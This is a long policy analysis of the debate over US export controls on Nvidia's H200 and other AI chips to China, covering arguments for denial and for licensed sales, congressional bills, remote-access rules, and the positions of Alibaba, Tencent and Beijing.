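The Export Control Reform Act commits the United States to restricting exports that would "make a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country". Meeks and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren cited these words against the H200 licences in a letter quoted by Fox News. They added that the Justice Department had itself described such chips as "integral to modern military applications". Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, listed such applications for Congress in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (Pottinger, 2026), including nuclear weapons, cyber warfare, surveillance, drones and simulations for training soldiers.

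McGuire thinks the customer screening in the January 2026 rule cannot keep the chips away from such uses. The exporter must certify that the buyer screens its customers properly, but Commerce has few ways to prove that a certification is knowingly false or that a buyer has broken it. CNAS (2026) called the rule's safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable".

Inspections would help only a little. According to a bipartisan letter, American officials need permission from the Chinese authorities to check on exported goods, may wait weeks or months for it, and make the visit under escort. The House Select Committee on China cites the letter in connection with chipmaking machines, which are easier to check than chips. An inspector can see whether a machine is where it should be, but finding every H200 in its rack at a Tencent data centre would not show who had used the chips over the network.

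McGuire (2025) argues in *Protecting the Foundation* for rules that cover all of China, because lists of named firms are easy to evade. His argument is about chipmaking tools, but the same reasoning applies to chips.

This is the best-supported step in the argument, because it holds even if Tencent's managers are honest. But it shows only that a seller cannot rule out military use, not how often such use occurs or how much an American chip would add to what the army already has.

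The Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, a figure Feith (2026) gave to the Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream*. That is only 1% or 2% of American output, but the Chinese state could give the army priority. If it did, refusing to sell Tencent 150,000 H200s might do little to limit the army's computing power. A refusal on that scale makes more sense if the aim is to hold back Chinese AI as a whole.

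### The second argument

Many supporters of denial have this wider aim, though they often don't separate it from the military one. Mast told a hearing in January 2026 that China buys chips to take them from American companies, to put a Chinese company ahead of an American one, or to make its military stronger than America's, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026) reports. Only the last of these aims is military. Moolenaar likewise called advanced chips "foundational to economic growth and military power" in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026).

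After listing military uses, Pottinger argues separately that H200s will help subsidised Chinese companies compete with American AI developers and cloud providers. He says this would put hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment at risk and let China take a larger share of a very valuable market.

The competitive argument for denying access applies even if the chips are never put to military use. If Alibaba could prove that no soldier or spy would ever use its H200s, the military argument would collapse, but Alibaba would still use them to train better Qwen models and sell cloud services that compete with Amazon's and Google's. IAPS calculates that 100,000 H200s could in theory let the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek serve more than 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reportedly has.

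McGuire estimates that selling China a million H200s, roughly the most the January rule would allow, would increase the AI computing power it installs in 2026 by 250% over what it could install using only its own chips. Moolenaar's committee adds that making the H200s uses memory and packaging capacity that American data centres are short of.

Another version of the argument concerns which country develops the most powerful AI first. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told the Select Committee in April 2026 that AI systems will at some point begin to meaningfully speed up their own improvement. He argued that the first country to reach this point will have a growing advantage that others may never close. On this view, it hardly matters which Chinese company gets there or whether it has military ties, because the Chinese state would benefit from the country's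 lead.

The Trump administration accepted much of this reasoning in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which described computing power as the basis of "both economic dynamism and novel military capabilities" and called for denying it to adversaries. American Compass quotes the plan in arguing against the H200 sales.

The two arguments lead to different policies. A licence that keeps out military users addresses the first, if anyone can enforce it, but no customer check can address the second, because there the problem is ordinary civilian customers. Likewise, the November rule's exemption for recommendation systems makes sense only if weapons and spying are a greater worry than ByteDance's profits.

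The two arguments are also open to different objections. Evidence that Tencent has no dealings with the army would weaken the first. The second would be weaker if denial did not slow Chinese companies, or if it pushed them to build a chip industry they would otherwise have neglected.

Supporters of denial reply that China will pursue self-reliance whether or not it can buy American chips. Pottinger calls it fantasy to expect Beijing to let its companies become "addicted" to them. He quotes Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who said that China imports technology in order "to catch up better". Feith points out that China built up its solar, battery and high-speed rail industries without comparable American controls to provoke it. His examples support this view, but controls may still speed up the effort, because a Chinese company that can buy H200s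 has less reason to put up with an inferior Huawei chip.

The second argument also has no obvious limit. If the danger is a stronger Chinese AI industry, American companies should withhold anything that helps it, including access to their models. The Export Control Reform Act gives this argument mixed support. It treats leadership in technology as a matter of national security, but it also states that such leadership requires American companies to be competitive in global markets, which Nvidia could cite in favour of selling.

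### The bills in Congress

Most of what these lawmakers want would require Congress to limit the Commerce Department's discretion, which they have tried to do through several bills. Three of those bills are close to passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets military policy.

| Bill | What it would do | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress a larger role in chip exports | Negotiators have agreed to put it in the defence bill |
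| Chip Security Act | Require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad | Negotiators have agreed to put it in the defence bill |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China, then extend US controls to their companies | Negotiators have agreed to put it in the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give Commerce clear power over the remote use of chips | The House has passed it |
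| SCALE Act | Tie chip export limits to what China can make in volume | The Select Committee has urged Congress to pass it |
| Meeks's bill | Block sales of the most advanced chips, the H200 included | Meeks introduced it in December 2025 |

The AI Overwatch Act would most directly affect sales to Tencent and Alibaba. Mast modelled it on Congress's reviews of foreign arms sales, which began in 1976, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. In the version he introduced, Commerce would notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution, as Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

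A joint resolution to block a licence needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, and the president's Commerce Department would already have decided to approve the licence. In 2019 Congress passed three such resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. The review would therefore seldom stop a sale, though it would give Congress advance notice and a chance to embarrass the administration.

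The bill has bipartisan support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, despite White House opposition (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). In July its supporters got it into the Senate's defence bill, with the ban on Blackwell-class chips shortened from two years to 18 months (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The House's defence bill had no comparable provisions.

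The Nvidia scandal in November gave the bills new momentum. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker in January, promised to work to keep them in the final text, and the White House added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The administration had still not endorsed the bills.

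On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the bills, the last of the lawmakers whose consent they needed, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century. A year earlier Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House backing, that removed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for AI chips. This time the bills have survived the stage at which such campaigns usually succeed. But negotiators softened the Match Act, which would now require foreign toolmakers to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of banning the work outright.

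The three bills fall well short of what McGuire wants. As Eastland describes it, the AI Overwatch Act's ban starts with Blackwell-class chips, which President Trump has already said China should not have. The H200 is a generation older, so Commerce could apparently keep licensing it to Tencent and Alibaba.

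## The case for selling under licence

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced on social media that he would allow the H200 sales, which the AI Overwatch Act would apparently leave alone. He wrote that Nvidia could ship the chip to "approved customers" in China and that 25% would go to the United States, as DW reported. In the full post (*Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25*, copied by TrumpDailyPosts, 2025), he blamed the Biden administration for making American companies spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted, and promised AMD and Intel the same approach.

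People who oppose tighter controls disagree about whether China still wants American chips. Some think licensed sales can keep Chinese companies tied to American technology. Others think Beijing has already closed the market, so further controls will mostly hurt American companies.

### How the administration settled on the H200

Officials considered everything from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market with them and overwhelming Huawei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Trump chose the H200 after concluding that it carried a lower security risk, because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance. One, the CloudMatrix 384, links 384 of Huawei's Ascend chips to make up for each chip's weakness. Officials also judged that Huawei might make millions of AI chips in 2026, according to Outlook Business'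 *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei*. That figure is hard to reconcile with the much lower estimate that Feith gave the Senate.

The 25% charge raised a legal problem because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government turned it into a tax on imports. In January 2026 Trump put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips that don't help build up the US technology supply chain. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the tariff would presumably apply to an H200 made in Taiwan that passes through the United States on its way to China.

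Commerce gave only brief reasons for moving the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the change necessary to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Neither statement explains how selling chips to Tencent helps American AI. Other officials, and Nvidia, have made that argument more fully.

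### Older chips and the conditions on them

Supporters of licensed sales argue that the chips China may buy are less powerful than those American companies already use. A Blackwell B300 has more than three times the total processing performance of an H200, and the administration justified the sale partly on the grounds that the H200 was 18 months behind Nvidia's latest chips. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, called the H200 a "suboptimal chip" at a House hearing in January 2026. When a Democrat asked about nuclear weapons design and military logistics, Kratsios replied that China already had chips that could do this work, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

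Under BIS's January rule, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies. These limits don't rise when Nvidia releases a new generation, so the gap between the chips that qualify and Nvidia's newest should widen for as long as BIS leaves the limits unchanged.

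It is odd that BIS attached so many conditions to the sale of older chips if they do so little harm. Kratsios answered that the danger depends on the number of chips, and that the government was "not opening the floodgates". BIS likewise said the conditions were meant to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding American capabilities or supply. This is consistent, since a thousand H200s could be harmless even if a million would be dangerous. The ban on military users is harder to reconcile with what Kratsios told the hearing. If the army already has the chips it needs, the ban achieves little, and if more chips would help the army, his answer didn't meet the objection.

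### Keeping Chinese developers dependent

In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", Quartz reported. He was defending sales of the H20, a weaker chip than the H200, and wanted the United States to stay one step ahead of what China could build. Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop* that Jensen Huang has largely convinced Trump and Lutnick that such sales keep China dependent and discourage it from developing alternatives.

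The dependence comes mostly from software. Programmers who use Nvidia's chips write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and code written for it doesn't run directly on Huawei's chips. A company that wants to switch has to rewrite and retest its code, and each model it trains on Nvidia hardware adds to that work. Meanwhile Huawei lacks the demanding customers who would find the faults in its software. Rich McCormick, a Republican congressman, supported the H200 sales so that America could "continue to be the standard, rather than the beta".

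This plan depends on Beijing's cooperation, and American officials had described the plan on television. Four days after Trump's announcement, David Sacks, his adviser on AI, told Bloomberg that China was rejecting the H200 to support Huawei. The administration had hoped to take market share from Huawei with "lagging" chips, he said, but "the Chinese government has figured that out", according to TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. Lutnick told the Senate in April 2026 that Beijing had not yet let its companies buy the H200, according to The Standard's *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*. Phelix Lee, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks Huang's own arguments alerted Beijing to the risk of relying on foreign chips, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push*.

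The terms of sale also work against dependence. Chinese buyers face a cap on volume, a 25% duty that may raise the price, and licences that took more than half a year to arrive. An engineer in Shenzhen choosing a platform for the next five years might reasonably prefer Huawei. Flooding the market would have created dependence more effectively, but it would have given China far more computing power. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* describes the H200 decision as an attempt at compromise.

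Defenders can reply that Chinese companies want the chips even if their government doesn't. Lee says most people in the industry would privately agree that access to Nvidia is ideal, and sales picked up in the autumn of 2026. But Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) that Beijing allows the purchases because they relieve a shortage while its own chips improve, and that it can stop them at any time.

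Burnham's argument is stronger. A government that decides how many chips its companies may import, and holds shipments back when it chooses, still controls how dependent it is. Lutnick's argument holds only in the narrower sense that the H200s Beijing does let in slow the move to Huawei a little.

### Huawei's orders and Nvidia's revenue

Sacks said in July 2025 that selling less advanced chips could "deprive Huawei" of market share, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). Huang likewise argues that restrictions help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

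Selling Nvidia's H200 to Chinese companies takes orders from Huawei only if Huawei has chips to spare. If it does, an H200 sold to Alibaba replaces a Huawei Ascend chip, and China's total computing power hardly changes. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, the H200 adds to China's total. The officials who expected Huawei to make millions of chips therefore had a reason to approve the sales, while people who believe the lower estimates have a reason to oppose them. But the high estimate also weakens the argument that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia, because buyers who can get plenty of good Huawei chips need Nvidia less.

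Nvidia also says the sales support American jobs and manufacturing, and supporters add that the revenue pays for research. Huang put China's data-centre market at $50 billion a year, while analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence thought the H200 could earn $10 billion a year there if Beijing allowed it to be sold. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that H200 sales to China made up about 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the three months to October 2026.

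Customers based in China brought in $7.9 billion, or about 8% of Nvidia's revenue, in the quarter to 26 July, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). H200 sales to China were below 1% of data-centre revenue in that quarter, so most of the money must have come from other products.

But when Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November, Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, left those sales out of its forecast. She also said the new remote-access rule would not reduce total revenue, because so many customers were waiting for advanced chips (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). If Nvidia can sell everything it makes, a sale to Tencent funds no more research than a sale to an American company would.

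The best answer from defenders of licensed sales is the January rule's condition on foundry capacity. If exporters actually meet it, sales to China add to revenue instead of replacing other sales, though Moolenaar's committee objects that H200s also use scarce memory and packaging. The revenue argument would be stronger if demand elsewhere fell.

### Watching a known buyer

Defenders also argue that Washington can supervise a licensed buyer better than one that gets chips through smugglers or intermediaries. An H200 application names the buyer, describes its security measures and lists its remote users from China and other restricted countries. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that BIS had screened the buyers, refused some orders and required inspections as a condition of sale. He didn't say whether any inspections had taken place. When senators asked Lutnick in February whether he trusted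 the Chinese to respect the restrictions, he deferred to Trump, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026).

In early 2026 Commerce showed Nvidia its proposed licence conditions, and Nvidia passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, then explained the Chinese companies' position to US agencies on a call. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports these details from a congressional committee's summary of Teter's testimony. Commerce replied that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with licence applicants, and that the result was "lengthy and robust". That is a fair defence of talking to Nvidia, the applicant, but Alibaba and ByteDance were the companies the conditions were supposed to restrain. It isn't known whether Commerce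 accepted any of their edits.

A licence lets officials monitor only the licensed chips. Alibaba asked for about 950,000 chips and got approval for less than a tenth of them, so it still has good reason to look elsewhere. Licensed sales would replace hidden ones only if they met demand, which the cap on volume is meant to prevent.

### The market already lost

The Brookings commentary *Ball game’s over* (June 2026) dismisses the hope of managing China's dependence. It argues that Beijing no longer regards American chip companies as reliable and won't let them regain their old position, whatever Washington permits.

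The main evidence for selling under licence is the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with American rules. Nvidia earned $12 billion to $15 billion from it in 2024. Washington blocked sales in April 2025, which led Nvidia to write off $5.5 billion, and allowed them again in July. By then Chinese authorities were telling companies not to buy the chip. According to this argument, they had learned that Washington would cut off any American chip that Chinese companies used too effectively.

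Brookings also compares chips with payment cards. In the early 2000s Beijing kept out Visa and Mastercard, whose networks were better, while its own UnionPay developed. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard did not process its first domestic payment there until 2024. By this reasoning, Beijing will accept weaker AI models for some years to build a strong chip industry. It can wait because DeepSeek and others adapt their models to Huawei's chips, and because it cares more about spreading good-enough AI through the economy than about having the best model.

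The commentary argues that if the Chinese market is gone, Washington should protect American sales everywhere else. It warns against extending chip controls to third countries, excluding Chinese AI models from the United States and other markets, and restricting American and allied companies' access to Chinese memory chips. Countries that face burdensome rules may buy Chinese chips instead as these improve. The November rule did extend chip controls to third countries.

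The claim that American companies have "exactly zero market share" in China is out of date, since Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s there in the quarter to October. The broader judgment has held up better. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

The argument has a more serious weakness. Brookings says Chinese companies don't need American chips, but it also says their models lag because export controls have left them short of computing power, and that they would be "delighted" to get more. Supporters of denying sales could quote this as proof that the controls work.

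Brookings also calls the use of American chips in overseas data centres marginal. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year. Some of that would come from non-Chinese customers, but even the lower figure is more than four times the annual rate of H200 sales to China. Kress replied that other customers would take the chips, but that doesn't reduce Chinese demand. Much of the market that Brookings considers lost had moved to South-east Asia.

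Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted by Brookings, says large Chinese purchases of the H200 "could slow adoption of domestic alternatives" and bring back dependence on a platform that Washington controls. Lutnick hoped for this result, and Triolo thinks it explains why Beijing won't allow the purchases.

### Licences in January, tighter rules in November

The administration made it easier to sell H200s to Tencent in January 2026, then made it harder to rent chips to the company in November. The two rules are consistent in principle. In January BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China, which Kratsios said would stop them from competing abroad with American cloud companies such as Amazon. But Chinese companies could still rent American chips abroad, including chips newer than the H200.

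Officials therefore presented the November rule as closing a gap. BIS called it "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On 20 November Bessent said that sales of older chips needed no further limits because "the remote access has been curtailed", according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*.

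This makes sense if the policy is to sell limited numbers of older chips for use in China and withhold the newest chips everywhere. It fits less well with the other arguments for selling. American officials can inspect a data centre in Malaysia without Beijing's permission, so a government that wanted to monitor Chinese users might prefer them to be there. Engineers who rent Nvidia chips also write software for CUDA, so renting out chips serves the aim of keeping them dependent on American technology just as well as selling them does.

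The officials' explanation doesn't account for the timing either. Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Caputo and Curi report, from interviews with six officials and others briefed on the discussions, that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November 2026, but Lutnick and Kessler resisted. Lutnick warned that acting would start a trade war with China. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick over the delay.

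A small group in the administration was drafting a remote-access rule by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*. The idea therefore predates the Nvidia scandal, but the scandal probably gave Bessent the advantage he had lacked. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that he got his way hours before leaving for Asia with Trump, and calls the rule a defeat for Lutnick. Asked about the dispute that day, Trump described one view as not wanting to insult China and the other as doing "what you have to do", and declined to call either wrong. Four days later he said he had "not lost confidence" in Lutnick, whose department still decides on H200 licences.

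## The case made by the companies and by Beijing

The Chinese companies say little publicly about American chip rules. Alibaba and ByteDance suggested their edits to the H200 licence conditions privately, through Nvidia, and a company waiting for the Commerce Department to approve its order has little reason to attack the department. The companies do openly dispute the Pentagon's Section 1260H list of "Chinese military companies". The Pentagon added Tencent in January 2025, and Alibaba and Baidu on 8 June 2026. Beijing objects to both the list and the chip rules.

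### Commercial companies with foreign shareholders

Tencent called its listing a mistake and said it was "neither a military enterprise nor a military supplier", according to CGTN's *Chinese companies refute U.S. defense department listing* (2025). A commentator quoted by China Daily said Tencent earns most of its money from video games, advertising and mobile payments. Baidu called the idea that it was a military company "entirely baseless", according to AFP's *Pentagon says Alibaba, Baidu and other tech firms aiding China's military* (2026).

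Alibaba made the fullest case, in a lawsuit it filed in California in June 2026. According to AFP's *Alibaba Sues Pentagon Over Blacklist Designation* (2026), it described itself as a publicly traded e-commerce and cloud company whose biggest shareholders include JPMorgan, Citigroup and BlackRock. It said its board is independent, no director has a military affiliation, and it builds its products for shops, logistics and office computing. AP reports that the company also said it holds no military certification or licence.

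These facts support Alibaba's claim to be a commercial company, but they don't address Washington's main worry. BlackRock can sell its shares if it dislikes what Alibaba does, but it can't refuse a Chinese security agency's demands on Alibaba's behalf. The missing certification is better evidence, though the army could still buy ordinary cloud services without it.

### "A regulator is not an affiliate"

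The Pentagon listed Alibaba on two grounds, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). It found that Alibaba was "indirectly affiliated with" SASAC, which oversees state-owned enterprises, and that it was affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which made it a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry.

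Alibaba denies any relationship with SASAC. It acknowledges dealing with the ministry but says that every company operating in China must comply with it, including American ones. Alibaba argues in its complaint that "a regulator is not an affiliate." If ordinary compliance made a company an affiliate, the Pentagon could apply the same reasoning to Tesla, which makes cars in Shanghai and needs the ministry's approval to sell them.

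The companies' best argument is that the ministry regulates them, but the ministry also supervises the agency that oversees China's arms industry. Filing reports with the ministry on a cloud service is different from running a research project for it, and the Pentagon didn't make clear in its short explanation which kind of relationship it meant.

### A label without an explanation

Alibaba spent months trying to settle the matter before it sued. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Cabili (2026) in *Alibaba sues the Pentagon*, it sent the Pentagon evidence that it had no involvement with the Chinese army, answered questions and submitted a formal reply, but never heard back. It then learned of its listing from the Federal Register. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to publish its evidence (The Next Web, *Alibaba sues the Pentagon to get off its Chinese military companies list*, 2026).

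Alibaba had some warning, because the Pentagon briefly published a largely similar list in February before withdrawing it without explanation. The stronger complaint is that Alibaba had to rebut a finding without knowing the basis for it. Other companies have challenged their listings in court. Xiaomi was removed from the list after suing, but the drone maker DJI lost its case.

Alibaba also claims that the label damages its business. It says that lobbyists who had represented it for years dropped it, and that the listing makes it harder to raise money and find American partners. Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026) quotes Alibaba's statement that the label "casts a shadow over every US relationship the company maintains".

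Formally, a 1260H listing limits what the Pentagon can buy. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been unable to sign or renew contracts with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it must also stop buying their products through other suppliers. But Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026) argues that many multinational companies will cut their ties with a listed firm rather than work out what the law still allows. This is plausible, but the only specific loss Alibaba has described publicly is the pressure on lobbyists, and in October Reuters' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* reported a court order easing it. Tencent said when it was listed in 2025 that the designation had no impact on its operations, and the Commerce Department later approved chip sales to the company.

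Getting off the list would not free Alibaba from the chip rules, because the headquarters test would still apply to it.

### National security as a pretext

The Chinese government argues more broadly that Washington stretches the idea of national security to hold back Chinese competitors. After the June listings, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian criticised "discriminatory lists" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on June 9, 2026*, 2026). The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) accused the United States of abusing state power and asked for "fair, impartial, and non-discriminatory treatment" of Chinese companies.

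China's foreign and commerce ministries criticized the remote-access rule in similar terms in November. The foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that Washington was applying its law to business outside the United States, as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule interfered with trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries and would "undermine market rules", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both also said the rule went against understandings between the two countries' leaders, but neither identified a particular promise that Washington had broken.

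Beijing can fairly argue that Washington has commercial aims as well as military ones. Some of the best evidence comes from American politicians such as Brian Mast and Matt Pottinger, who both gave commercial reasons for denying China chips. The November rule is also less strict for American cloud operators in Malaysia than for local ones.

That doesn't make the military concern a pretext, since a government can have both motives. The ministries' statements also don't mention how hard it is to check how a chip is used in China. Beijing could weaken the case for denying it chips by giving inspectors freer access, but neither ministry offered this in its November statement.

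China also favours its own companies in its home market, and its officials have discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips. This weakens Beijing's appeal to market rules more than it weakens the companies' complaint about the lists, because a company like Baidu has no control over Chinese trade policy.

### Beijing's countermeasures

When the Pentagon listed Tencent in January 2025, Beijing protested but took no visible action. It retaliated after the June 2026 update to the list. On 22 June the commerce ministry barred ten American companies from receiving exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The companies included the drone makers Red Cat and Teal Drones, the military vehicle maker Oshkosh Defense, and two rare-earth producers, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. The same day, the finance ministry barred government bodies from buying products made by 46 American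 companies, including Lockheed Martin.

MOFCOM (2026) said that the US had left China "no choice" and described all the companies as military-related. The measures did the companies little harm. Geopolitechs notes that most of the 46 had no realistic prospect of selling to the Chinese government, because the United States has banned arms sales to China since 1989. The finance ministry also exempted American-owned companies that operate in China. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) suggests that Beijing was trying to avoid a serious escalation. But China had never before used a procurement ban against American companies, and Geopolitechs reads it as a warning to those that do sell to Chinese government bodies.

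The June order is in tension with Beijing's complaint about long-arm jurisdiction, because it forbids any person or organisation, in any country, to pass Chinese-made dual-use items to the ten companies. A German trader who resold Chinese magnets to Red Cat would break Chinese law, much as a Malaysian operator can break American law by renting out Nvidia chips.

In October 2026 Beijing proposed controls on its own AI technology. The draft adds 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports, and 23 of them concern AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

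- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower draft rule. It would cover large or high-ranking models only if their developers trained them on "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security or the economy. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 both have more than 2 trillion parameters. Foreign customers could still use covered models through apps and websites, and the draft exempts technology that is already public.

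Running a covered model in a data centre abroad would count as an export, though a company using its own foreign data centre might get a licence automatically. If Alibaba wanted to run one on many rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia, it could need Beijing's permission for the model, and the data centre could need Washington's permission for the chips.

The commerce ministry presents the draft export-control catalogue as a routine update, not retaliation, and says it targets no country and is meant to prevent misuse of AI. But Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, linked it to foreign pressure in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). He argued that some countries restrict China's research while forcing it to hand over technology, and that the catalogue would stop them from "cherry-picking" China's best work.

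The draft seems to imitate American controls more than it replies to them. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the same as the one in President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, and both governments cite the danger of misuse to justify their controls. China can still object to being singled out, but the draft makes it harder to argue that controlling AI exports for security reasons is illegitimate in itself.

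### Golden shares

The strongest objection to the companies' case is that they are less independent of the Chinese state than they claim. Critics point to golden shares, known in China as "special management shares", which are small stakes that give a state body more power than an ordinary stake of that size would. The state usually takes 1% of an important subsidiary, and it has commonly used such stakes since 2015 to influence private news and content companies, according to The Irish Times (2023).

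The China Internet Investment Fund, which the country's internet regulator set up, holds some of the best-known government stakes in Chinese technology companies through its subsidiaries. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat* reports a stake in ByteDance, and Sawt Beirut cites business registration records showing two in Alibaba subsidiaries.

| Unit | Holder of the 1% stake | Director appointed |
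|---|---|---|
| Beijing ByteDance Technology, ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary | A subsidiary of the China Internet Investment Fund | Wu Shugang, a government official |
| Youku Film and Television, part of Alibaba's video business | An investment vehicle of the state-owned Zhejiang Media Group | Jin Jun, who manages one of the media group's subsidiaries |
| Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology, an Alibaba unit | A subsidiary of the China Internet Investment Fund | Zhou Mo, who has the same name as an official at the internet regulator |

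Angela Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, studied the government's stakes in ByteDance and in Sina, which owns the social network Weibo. She concluded that they let the government appoint a director, veto important decisions and intervene more directly in content, according to Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*. Sayari, which sells corporate ownership data, describes such a stake as 1% ownership with "100% veto power" in its brief on golden shares.

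That slogan goes beyond the evidence. The rights differ between deals, and it is unclear what the government gained in many of them, according to The New Zealand Herald. People involved in the Guangzhou Lujiao deal said in the same report that the regulator wanted tighter control over content on Youku and on Alibaba's web browser, UCWeb. A director's power to block videos does not obviously include the power to give the army computing time on Alibaba's servers.

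If officials can already make such demands of any Chinese company, as Donald Clarke argued, the stakes also add little to the state's power. They are better evidence of close supervision than of military work.

In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Beijing opened a security review, and the companies had to reverse the sale, even though Manus had moved abroad and the Chinese state did not own it. ChinaTalk notes that the October draft would write this power into export law by requiring a licence when control of a listed technology passes to a foreign owner.

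### Roles in the national AI plans

Beijing also gives private companies roles in its AI policy. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. That November the Ministry of Science and Technology chose Baidu to lead work on driverless cars, Tencent on medical imaging, iFlytek on voice technology, and Alibaba's cloud business on "city brains", which manage traffic and other urban services. The ministry later extended the group to 15 companies, including Huawei.

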